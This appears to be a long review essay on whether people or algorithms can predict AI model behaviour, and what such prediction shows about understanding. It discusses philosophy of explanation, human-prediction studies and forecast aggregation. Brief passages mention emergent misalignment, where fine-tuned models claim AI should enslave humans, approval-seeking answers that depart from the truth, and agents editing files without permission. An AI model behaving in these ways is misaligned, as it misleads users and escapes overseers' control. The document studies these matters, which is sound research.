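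The results also don't show whether playing improves calibration. The average loss rose from about 1.3 on the first 14 questions to about 1.5 on the last 14, assuming the results page lists them in the order of play, but the later questions may have been harder. The game has no before-and-after test and no comparison group. It also covers GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns that newer models behave differently.

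In a later questionnaire, *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asks for probabilities and 90 percent ranges on about 30 questions, and offers to email people once a year from 2026 to 2030 about how their forecasts have held up. The AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes, also collects forecasts of AI progress. Both concern what future systems will be able to do, and someone could forecast that well without being able to predict how a particular model will answer the next question.

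Nobody seems to have tested whether calibration training improves people's predictions of a language model's answers. Chandrasekaran's workers got better at predicting Vicki with feedback, so practice can improve accuracy, at least for a crude model and a single repeated question. In a similar experiment, researchers could ask for a probability with each prediction and show one group how often it had been right at each level of confidence. They could then test both groups on unfamiliar questions, to see whether the training transfers, and on the model's next version, to see whether trained users notice that their old confidence no longer matches their accuracy.

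## Whether successful prediction shows understanding

Researchers who use prediction to test explanations rarely spell out why the test should work. The argument seems to have two premises:

- To understand a system is, at least, to know what it would do if conditions changed.
- Counterfactual simulation measures this knowledge.

Predicting a system well doesn't by itself show that someone understands it, although that is the usual conclusion. If understanding a system requires at least knowing how it will behave, then people who predict it badly don't understand it. People who predict it well have met that requirement but may fail others. To infer understanding from their success, we also have to assume that people rarely predict well without understanding the system.

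### Understanding as an ability

The first premise comes mainly from the philosopher James Woodward, who argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation should let people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For example, someone who can explain why a weight stretched a spring should also be able to say what a heavier weight would have done. In counterfactual simulation, people answer the same kind of question about an AI model.

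Alison Hills (2016) treated understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. People who have this understanding can explain why it is so, explain similar cases, and infer an outcome when given the reason for it. A prediction test measures whether people can infer outcomes but not whether they can explain them, so even a perfect score would show only part of what Hills meant by understanding.

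On Henk de Regt's account, understanding also depends on who is trying to understand. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, argued that whether a theory is intelligible depends on context and can change over time. By their central criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. De Regt used the same criterion in a later book, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses in *Understanding Scientific Understanding*.

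De Regt's criterion is nearly the opposite of Lipton's strict simulatability, which requires a person to work through the model's calculation. The people who predicted forest types by adding up attribution bars nearly met Lipton's definition, but they did no better than anyone else once the bars were removed. To apply De Regt's criterion, researchers could ask people how a change would affect the model's prediction, such as whether a longer time in the job would make it more or less likely to predict that an employee will leave.

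### Hempel's symmetry and Scriven's counterexamples

Philosophers of science debated a similar question in the mid-twentieth century. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. To explain a cannonball's path, a physicist derives it from the laws of motion and the ball's initial speed and direction. The same derivation, made before the shot, would have been a prediction. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1965) split this "symmetry thesis" into the claims that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first claim and conceded that the second was "open to question".

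Inferring understanding from good prediction resembles Hempel's second claim, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Critics soon found counterexamples to that claim. Michael Scriven pointed out that cows lying down in a field may allow someone to predict a storm, but don't explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* defends Hempel by noting that his thesis covered only predictions derived from scientific laws, and the prediction from the cows isn't. This defense doesn't work for Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and the pole's shadow is 10 meters long, the laws of optics imply that the pole is 10 meters tall, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height.

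Woodward's questions separate these cases from real explanations. If a farmer made the cows stand up, the storm would still come. If someone changed the shadow by moving a lamp, the pole would stay the same height. People who rely on the cows will predict well until something other than the weather affects them. Counterfactual tests can therefore expose shallow knowledge that ordinary forecasting tests would miss, but only if the changes break the link the predictor relies on.

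Scriven also attacked the first claim. Only people with syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, so a patient's syphilis seems to explain the paresis. But few people with syphilis develop it, so a doctor who knew of the infection should still have predicted that this patient would not. Hempel replied that a necessary condition doesn't explain an outcome by itself, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won a sweepstake. This is a good reply if the question is why this patient developed paresis when most others with syphilis didn't. But syphilis does explain why the patient developed paresis and an uninfected neighbor didn't. That explanation supports a firm prediction that the neighbor won't develop paresis, but not a prediction that the patient will.

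Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, proposed a looser connection of this kind. An explanation doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the original event, but it should help people derive new predictions, which then test it. One of Hempel's own examples illustrates this well. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Galileo derived this fact from laws of motion, and the same laws implied something that perhaps nobody had observed, that shots equally far above and below 45 degrees travel equally far. In modern notation, and ignoring air resistance,

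Range = v² × sin(2θ) / g

where v is the speed of the shot, θ is the elevation and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Elevations of 30 and 60 degrees give the same range because sin 60° equals sin 120°. A gunner who knew only the rule of thumb would do as well as Galileo on any question about 45 degrees, but could only guess how 30 degrees compares with 60.

Douglas also argued that a successful new prediction is better evidence for an explanation than a good fit to known facts, because people can adjust an explanation to fit what they already know. Feeling that they understand doesn't protect them against this, since that feeling can come from hindsight and overconfidence.

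### Predicting a social media feed

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) compared people's predictions of an algorithm's behavior with their theories about the algorithm. Each of 1,250 online participants saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. They could see each post's text, date, and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views, but were given no description of the algorithm.

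Participants studied the feed for at least a minute, starting with 12 posts, half from near the top of the ranking and half from near the bottom. They then predicted which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, over ten practice questions and 30 test questions. They received feedback only on the practice questions. Afterwards they described how they thought the algorithm worked.

The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it met three conditions:

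- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes to mind easily in that setting. People looking at a feed think of likes, but not of commas.
- It is compact, meaning that people can treat it as a single concept. Toxicity is one concept, but likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views, is not.
- It is aligned, meaning that people who apply the concept themselves get the same results as the algorithm. The researchers broke this condition in some algorithms by swapping the ranks of some posts at random.

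An algorithm can meet all three conditions even if it is computationally complex. The five that met them ranked posts by likes, date, severe toxicity, writing quality, or how far the posts were presented as factual. The last two relied on ratings by GPT-4o, which is far more complex than a program that counts commas.

People predicted these five algorithms correctly 85 percent of the time and the other 20 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy was at least 79.6 percent for each algorithm that met the conditions and at most 61.6 percent for each of the others. People can evidently predict a very complicated model without any explanation, as long as it does a familiar task the way they would.

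The evidence that all three conditions are necessary is weaker. The researchers decided which algorithms met which conditions, and alignment is by definition close to predictability. Five of the 20 less predictable algorithms included random noise, which lowered the best score anyone could achieve. In an earlier version of the study, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. The researchers left it out of the later study, partly because it correlated so strongly with features that people notice.

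### Accurate predictions from wrong theories

Popowski and colleagues rated how well each participant's description matched the real algorithm. People whose description matched completely were right 97.5 percent of the time, those with a close match 90 percent, and those whose description was completely wrong 55 percent. People who found the rule could apply it easily, so the hard part was finding it. An explanation could therefore help a lot. Someone told that a feed favors posts with many commas would presumably predict it well, although almost nobody thought of commas unprompted.

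Only 133 participants described the algorithm closely or completely. Of these, 125 were predicting one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions, about half the people who saw those algorithms. (The paper reports 61 percent, which is hard to reconcile with about 50 people per algorithm.) The other half must have averaged between 70 and 80 percent to bring the overall accuracy to 85 percent. Many of them therefore predicted fairly well with a theory that was wrong or only partly right.

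Across all 25 algorithms, about 100 people scored at least 80 percent with a theory that bore little or no resemblance to the real algorithm. Guessing would produce about one such score among 1,250 people, so luck can't explain them. If everyone with a good theory also scored at least 80 percent, there would be about 233 high scorers, and 43 percent of them would have the wrong theory. A high score would be about 11 times as common among people with a good theory as among the rest, which would make it strong evidence of a good theory. But good theories were so rare that a high scorer would be only slightly more likely than not to have one.

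The wrong theories predicted well because they relied on features that happened to correlate with the right ones. One woman put the post with fewer words on top and was right 87 percent of the time, although her algorithm ranked posts by a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns got nearly perfect scores by ranking posts lower if the posts were 15, 16 or 17 days old. Ranking by retweets, replies or views gave the same answer as ranking by likes on every pair the researchers compared, and ranking by lack of toxicity agreed with ranking by writing quality on 85 percent of pairs. Each question compared a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, and posts that far apart probably tend to differ in related features too.

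These participants passed a test on new posts, but the posts came from the same pool as the ones they had studied, so the correlations were still there. The first premise is about what a system would do if conditions changed, and a new example doesn't necessarily change the conditions. In a follow-up to the earlier version of the study, the researchers chose posts without the correlations people had been using, and accuracy fell.

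Other participants protected a failing theory by making it vaguer. More than 50 said they had added features after getting practice questions wrong. One began with the date of the post, then added replies and retweets, and suspected that political content mattered too. People with such theories rarely said how the features combined, so almost any ranking would have fit. Douglas warned about this kind of adjustment to known facts, and it's a reason to ask people for predictions instead of judging them by how well their account fits the examples they have seen.

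### Coins, chaos and chess

The other objection is that someone may understand a system thoroughly and still be unable to predict it. The simplest case is a random system. If an atom has a 50 percent chance of decaying in the next hour, a physicist who knows everything about it can predict whether it will decay no better than someone tossing a coin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes two ways to interpret such cases. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that we understand the unlikely outcomes of a random process just as well as the likely ones, because no further fact distinguishes them. The other view is that physics explains only the probability of decay, not the individual event. On either view, the physicist can show understanding by predicting how many atoms will decay. Of a million such atoms, the number that decay within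 the hour will almost certainly be within 2,000 of 500,000. Similarly, someone who understands a language model that answers inconsistently should be able to say how often it will answer yes, even if nobody can predict its next answer.

Chaotic systems follow fixed rules but are hard to predict far ahead. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Anyone can understand this rule completely, but a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average. If we know the starting value to within a millionth, the error grows to about a thousandth after ten steps, and the forecast is worthless after about 20. Someone who understands the rule can still predict the next few values, and can work out that the number will be below 0.1 about 20 percent of the time over a long run. An AI agent working on a long task may be similar, if a slightly different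 choice at the start leads to different choices later.

With a chess engine, the obstacle is instead the observer's own ability. Anyone who could predict the move that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, would make in every position could play at least as well by making those moves themselves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win, and they could expect it to beat nearly everyone. As a system becomes more capable, observers become less sure of its actions but more sure of the result. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a character much more intelligent than himself.

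Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses a thought experiment to show that forecasts of single moves can miss this kind of knowledge. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every move it might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play much worse.

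The observer also reacts differently to surprises from the two programs. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably a good one, so the observer's own prospects have worsened, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A test that scored only the forecast for each position would miss everything the observer knows about how the two programs differ.

Arbital exempts simple, closed domains from the argument. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, a person can already play perfectly, so no program can play better. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also restricts the claim to people without help from a machine, since anyone with a copy of the engine can run it. Even without such help, an observer may predict most of a strong engine's moves, because many positions have one obvious reply. But a club player with an independent 90 percent chance of predicting each of the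 engine's moves in a 40-move game has a 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent, chance of predicting them all. The player would miss four moves on average, and those may be the ones that win the game.

### AI systems that are better than their forecasters

People often predict what a system will do by asking what they would do in its place. This works only where they and the system would make the same decision. People who predicted this way missed the film-review classifier's mistakes, and with a system that is better than they are, they miss its best decisions.

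If a system is better than people at a task, their failure to predict its exact outputs is weak evidence against its explanations. An explanation that let an amateur predict every move of a chess engine would also let the amateur play like a grandmaster, which is more than we usually expect of an explanation. If people did predict such a system's outputs very accurately, we could reasonably suspect that the explanations revealed the answers.

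Researchers could ask people to predict the consequences of the system's actions instead. Someone who can't predict the code an AI agent will write may still be able to predict whether the program will pass its tests and whether the agent will change files it has no permission to touch. Exact prediction also remains possible where the system's decisions don't depend on superior ability. For example, users might learn to predict which requests a model refuses, even if it can find proofs they could never find.

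Forecasting consequences requires knowing what the system is trying to achieve. Everyone knows that a chess engine tries to win, but for other systems, Arbital suggests inferring a goal from the results of past actions and expecting similar results in future. This is reasonable, but two goals can produce the same results in every case so far, which is the problem that misled people in the study by Popowski and colleagues. A system that aims to give true answers and one that aims to give answers that users approve of will behave alike as long as users can recognize the truth, but not when the system knows more than its users and they can't check its answers.

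### What a sound test needs

These examples suggest five conditions that a test has to meet before we can draw conclusions from it.

The first condition is that people predict varied cases they haven't seen. If the questions resemble the practice examples, people can answer from memory, like a gunner who knows that a cannon fires farthest at 45 degrees but not why. New cases also prevent people from adjusting their account to fit answers they already know. The cases should vary because a theory can work for one kind of change and fail for another, and people need to know where it stops working.

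The test must also include cases in which the obvious shortcuts give the wrong answer. If the post with more likes in each pair always has more retweets too, someone who mistakenly thinks the rule is based on retweets will score as well as someone who knows the rule, however many questions the researchers ask. Ten pairs, each matching a post that has many likes and few retweets with one that has the reverse, would separate the two people completely. To find such cases, researchers have to think of the rival theories in advance. It helps to ask people how they made their predictions, which is how Popowski and colleagues discovered which correlations to remove.

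Researchers need a comparison group that gets no explanation, because people may already be able to predict the system without one. The participants who averaged 85 percent had no explanation. If the researchers had given everyone an explanation and found the same 85 percent, they might have wrongly credited the explanation for that accuracy.

A low prediction score may be due to the model's own inconsistency, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the highest achievable score, or ceiling. Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how inconsistent it is. But a chess engine may be perfectly consistent and still too hard for the observer to predict, and a ceiling calculated from consistency alone will then be higher than any person could reach.

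Finally, the predictor has to be competent in the task. Someone who doesn't know how a knight moves will predict a chess engine badly even if its explanation is excellent. This follows from de Regt's point that intelligibility depends on the skills of the person trying to understand. A result from doctors may not hold for patients, so researchers should recruit the people who will use the explanation. Competence also makes the second and third conditions more important, because a competent person can solve the task directly and ignore the explanation. When a system is better than every available predictor, no test of exact outputs can fully meet this condition, so researchers should ask about consequences instead.

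If people do better with an explanation than without it on a test like this, they have learned something from it that helps them predict how the system responds to the kinds of change the test included, so it is reasonable to trust their predictions about similar changes. They may still not know the mechanism, just as someone can work out what a refrigerator's controls do without knowing any thermodynamics. Their success is also weak evidence that they can predict the effects of changes outside the test, where a correlation that held throughout the test may fail.

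If they do no better, and the ceiling leaves room for improvement, the explanation gave these readers little they could use. It may still be faithful, since a model's weights would fail the same test. The readers may also have learned the right rule but applied it badly. Researchers can check this by asking readers to state the rule, although in the study by Popowski and colleagues, people who could state it seldom made mistakes.

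Even someone who understands a system and applies the rule perfectly can be wrong if something outside the system interferes. Hempel noted that anyone forecasting the position of Mars assumes that no unexpected comet will hit it. People who predict a chatbot's behavior similarly assume that its developer won't change its hidden instructions before the next question. If that assumption fails, a wrong prediction can't be used to judge how well they understood the chatbot before the change.

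## People compared with statistical and machine predictors

We can ask Meehl's question about people who predict AI systems. If a person and a formula have the same record of a target model's past outputs, and the person also has explanations of those outputs, does the person predict new outputs better than the formula?

Little evidence directly compares people with statistical predictors of AI behavior. Workers who practiced predicting Vicki's answers beat a rule that always picks the most common answer, but that rule is about the weakest formula possible, and explanations made no detectable difference. At least two studies tested both people who were given explanations and a statistical predictor that learned from examples. Neither was designed to answer Meehl's question, and only one of their comparisons gave the people and the predictor nearly the same information.

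### The ALMANACS benchmark

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built a set of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so a predictor can't score well just by knowing the facts. In one scenario, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single patient. The template has five blanks, including who is in the group and who the single patient is, and 15 possible phrases for each blank.

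Each topic has 15 templates, and each template produces 500 training questions and 50 test questions. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so a predictor may see the target model choose between orphans and a pianist, then have to predict its choice between journalists and an author. Remembering similar cases is less useful here than knowing which details affect the model's answers.

The target models were two small open ones, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, and the task was to predict the probability that the model would answer yes. If the true probability is y and the prediction is p, the penalty is

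D = y × ln(y/p) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y)/(1 − p))

A perfect prediction has a penalty of 0. Predicting 60 percent when the true figure is 80 percent has a penalty of 0.09.

GPT-4, rather than a person, made the predictions. For each test question, it read the ten most similar training questions from the same template, along with the probability that the target model would answer yes to each. In the control condition it read nothing else, and in the other conditions it also read an explanation of each of the ten answers, but never one for the test question. The researchers compared GPT-4 with four simple rules that used no explanations. The most elaborate was logistic regression, which represents the question's wording as numbers and converts a weighted sum of them into a probability.

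| Predictor | Average penalty, Flan-Alpaca | Average penalty, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Answer to the most similar question | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average for the three most similar questions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with similar questions that got different answers | 0.09 | 0.08 |
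| GPT-4 with the model's own justifications | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with influential words (attention) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with influential words (integrated gradients) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

None of the explanations reliably improved GPT-4's predictions. Vicuna's justifications seem to have made them worse, but most of that difference comes from one topic, situational awareness, where the penalty rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

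Logistic regression came close to GPT-4. It was fitted to up to 500 questions per template, while GPT-4 was given ten. But the researchers had generated hundreds of templates per topic and kept the 15 on which logistic regression did worst. It would presumably have done better on randomly chosen templates, so GPT-4's small lead doesn't show that GPT-4 is the better predictor.

GPT-4 could make use of a good explanation. Mills and colleagues also had it predict the outputs of an artificial model, a weighted sum of five scores converted into a probability. Without explanations, GPT-4's penalty was 0.54, compared with 0.35 for logistic regression. A rough account of which scores mattered most, and in which direction, lowered GPT-4's penalty to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. With either explanation GPT-4 beat logistic regression, which had none, but the explanations were accurate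 by design and covered every question.

Even with the exact weights, GPT-4 sometimes misapplied them, much as Goldberg's clinicians used their own weights inconsistently. In one published example, GPT-4 calculated a weighted sum of −1.24, made a sign error when converting it into a probability, and predicted 78 percent instead of 22.

Ten people also predicted Flan-Alpaca's answers to 375 questions from five of the topics, using the same ten examples that GPT-4 had. Explanations didn't clearly improve their overall scores either, although Flan-Alpaca's justifications and the lists of influential words helped them on hiring decisions. GPT-4 did better than the people on almost every topic and with almost every kind of explanation. Across all the test questions on those five topics, logistic regression and GPT-4 without explanations both had an average penalty of about 0.10. So even with explanations,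 the people probably did no better than logistic regression, though it was fitted to many more examples than they saw.

### An algorithm that reads the explanations

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, developed SimEvals, a way to check how much useful information an explanation contains before running a human study. Researchers train an algorithm to give the right answer from exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, and then test it on new examples. If the algorithm does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably isn't worth testing on people.

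They tried this on three tasks and compared the algorithm with people. The table shows the explanation that helped people most in each task.

| Task and explanation | People without it | People with it | Algorithm without it | Algorithm with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a classifier's output (LIME) | 70.7% | 81.9% | 82.3% | 94.2% |
| Say whether raising one feature would raise the output (LIME) | 48.6% | 69.4% | 55.6% | 94.5% |
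| Tell whether the training data contained an error (Shapley values) | 40.7% | 67.4% | 67.3% | 100% |

The algorithm learned from 16 examples in the first two tasks. With the same explanation, it beat people by 12 to 33 percentage points, so people missed much of the information in the explanations.

The two middle columns are the ones relevant to Meehl's question, since they compare people who had an explanation with an algorithm that did not. The people and the algorithm tied on two tasks, and the people did better on the third.

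The tie on the first task means little, because the people and the algorithm took different tests. The human figures come from Hase and Bansal's study and match its results for tabular data, which combine forward and counterfactual tests, while the algorithm took only a forward test. The students in that study also had to predict a neural network, whereas the example that Chen, Johnson and colleagues give of the algorithm's task uses a different kind of model. In the third task, participants looked at plots of a model's behavior on 1,000 cases and judged whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age before training it, so they weren't predicting its outputs.

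The second task is the fairest comparison. Twenty online workers per condition practiced on 15 examples from the same pool that the algorithm used. Those who saw LIME's feature weights were right 69.4 percent of the time (with a margin of error of about 12 points). The algorithm, which had no explanations, was right 55.6 percent of the time, and 1,000 examples raised its accuracy to only 60.3 percent. On this task, explanations probably improved predictions more than additional examples did.

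But LIME's weight for a feature almost directly shows whether raising that feature will raise the output. The algorithm learned this from only four examples and reached 93 percent accuracy, while many of the workers never worked it out. Shapley values look similar but don't have this meaning, and workers who saw them were right only 41 percent of the time. That is below chance even allowing for the margin of error, so some workers may have read them as if they were LIME weights. However, the difference between these workers and those who saw no explanation was not statistically significant.

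For the two tasks with new human data, the explanations that helped the algorithm most also helped people most. Researchers can therefore use SimEvals to eliminate explanations that contain nothing useful, but it may also give high scores to those that reveal the answer. With LIME and 100 training examples, the algorithm predicted the classifier's outputs perfectly, probably because LIME's weights add up to an approximation of the output.

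### Predicting where a model will succeed

Most users have no explanations when they decide whether to trust a chatbot with a task. They have to guess from its answers to other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments of this kind. Online participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

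When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change them. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81 percent of the time. People's inferences therefore follow patterns that a model can learn, as clinicians' judgments do.

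These inferences can still be wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one problem but failed a nearly identical one.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such mistakes can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users correctly judge the first model's limits but assume the second can do all mathematics, the second will give more wrong answers in practice.

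They tested eight language models for this effect, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe rather than people's own judgments. The score is higher when people are confident in a model's right answers and doubt its wrong ones. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 had the lowest score (0.379) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest (0.392). With that weighting, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the wrong answers, so people's estimated confidence in wrong answers was a little over 60 percent for both models. A difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more. It is more worrying that people's estimated confidence in wrong answers was high for all eight models.

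Researchers can also train a formula, called an assessor, to predict where a language model will succeed. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained 12 simple assessors for each of 41 language models. Each assessor learned from records of which exam questions its model had answered correctly, then predicted the model's success on new questions from their wording alone.

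Most of the assessors did little better than chance. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the best assessors gave the first a higher probability of success about 70 percent of the time. Prediction was harder when the researchers moved from exam questions to a separate set of reasoning problems.

To see what users could do with such forecasts, the researchers let the assessors reject questions that a model seemed likely to get wrong. The best language model answered 75 percent of the exam questions correctly, so it would get 25 out of 100 wrong. An assessor could cut the error rate to 10 percent by rejecting 30 of those 100 questions, but only if the model would get 18 of the 30 wrong. In practice, assessors could accept far fewer questions when the permitted error rate dropped from 20 to 10 percent, and almost none when it was below 5 percent.

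Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing assessors with people but didn't do so. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who had read an answer and its explanation scored about 60 percent. The best assessors scored higher on the same measure without seeing the answer, but they faced different questions and had trained on thousands of graded ones. They were also basic, since Pacchiardi and colleagues offered them as a baseline for others to improve on.

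### Models that predict themselves

A language model that predicts its own behavior has an advantage over any outside predictor, because it contains the mechanism that will produce the behavior. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can use this advantage. Models had to predict, for example, the second letter of their response to a prompt, or whether the response would favor a short-term gain, without first writing it out.

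The researchers trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behavior. On prompts from unfamiliar data sets, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its disadvantage.

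The self-predictions also shifted when the model's behavior changed. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its behavior had changed. Where its behavior changed, its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. An outside predictor with a record of only the old behavior could not have detected the change.

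Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally computes its response and then reports the second letter. This would explain why the model failed to predict properties of long responses, such as whether a film review it wrote would be positive. It also limits the skill's practical value, since anyone who can run the model can get the response directly.

The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer after someone asked "Are you sure?", a habit that matters more to users. Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent, so for this question a record of Llama's past behavior was as useful as being Llama. Nobody tested how well people would have done with the same record.

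*Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them so than they did before it or after further training had corrected the problem. These ratings might help people predict how often a model will misbehave, but not which requests will lead it to.

### Experts and the results of AI experiments

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, for instance that AI should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the researchers who discovered this effect surveyed experts before publishing it, and that the responses showed it was highly unexpected.

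Meehl's comparison requires many cases and a definite outcome. The survey shows that experts can miss an important result, but it can't show how often they do, since it covers a single finding that became famous partly because it was surprising. The outcome is also hard to define. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is sensitive to minor features of the training data, and that response length largely explained why it had seemed so easy to reverse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

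Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, came closer to meeting these conditions. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and removed the results. The task was to predict which method had done better on most of the benchmarks. This is a prediction about an experiment's outcome rather than a model's answer to a particular question.

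Their system was GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and supplied with summaries of related papers. On 45 pairs from language research, it was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for the majority vote of five experts. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic would have raised the human score to 60.0 percent, but the researchers could identify those experts only after seeing the results.

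The system got seven more of the 45 pairs right than the majority vote did, which could plausibly be luck. Its 77 percent accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that it can do the task, but no people attempted the full set.

The experts also had very different information from the system, which had learned from thousands of recorded outcomes. They relied on their own research experience and spent about nine minutes on each pair. The result therefore doesn't show that people are worse than a machine at combining the same evidence.

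Training on past outcomes made the system much more accurate. Without it, GPT-4.1 was right about 52 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they counted a prediction as wrong if it changed when they listed the two methods in the opposite order. A model that guessed independently for each order would score only 25 percent under this rule, so GPT-4.1 was probably better than its score suggests. They didn't apply this rule to the experts, which makes the system's lead over them more impressive.

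Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before each prediction left its accuracy at 48 percent. The researchers suspect that the reasoning, which GPT-4.1 had produced itself, was too poor to learn from. The version that beat the experts gave no reasons, which makes it more like one of Meehl's formulas than a clinician. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small models fine-tuned for a similar task matched or beat frontier models, so training on past outcomes still seems to matter more than general ability.

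A fairer test would let the experts practice on earlier pairs and see the results. They might improve, although such feedback wasn't enough for Goldberg's judges to match a formula's accuracy.

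## Combining the forecasts of several people

Several people may predict an AI system's behavior better together than any of them usually does alone. Suppose three people estimate the probability that a model will answer yes at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and it answers yes. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The mean of their forecasts is 0.6, which has a squared error of only 0.16.

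This happens whenever people disagree. Call the forecasts p₁ to p_k, their mean m, and the outcome x, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each person's error is (pᵢ − m) + (m − x). If we square this and average over the k people, the cross term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. That leaves

(m − x)² = (1/k) Σ (pᵢ − x)² − (1/k) Σ (pᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. In the example, the variance is (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.06, and 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. If the model had answered no, the average individual squared error would have been 0.42 and the squared error of the mean 0.36, so averaging would again have reduced the error by 0.06.

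The mean can still do worse than the best member of the group. The person who said 0.9 had an error of 0.01, but nobody knew in advance that this person's forecast would be the best.

Majority votes have no such guarantee. If five people each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right 68 percent of the time. But Hong and Roth's volunteers were right only 36 percent of the time when the researchers reversed a condition in the question. If five independent people each had that chance on every question, their majority would be right 25 percent of the time.

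### Errors that people share

How much a group gains depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose each person's error averages zero over many questions and has variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean's error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The table gives this variance as a fraction of one person's.

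| Number of forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts only reduces the error variance to 0.64 of one forecaster's, and adding a thousand more would barely help. Averaging two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 works better. If everyone's forecasts tend to be too high, averaging them doesn't reduce that bias.

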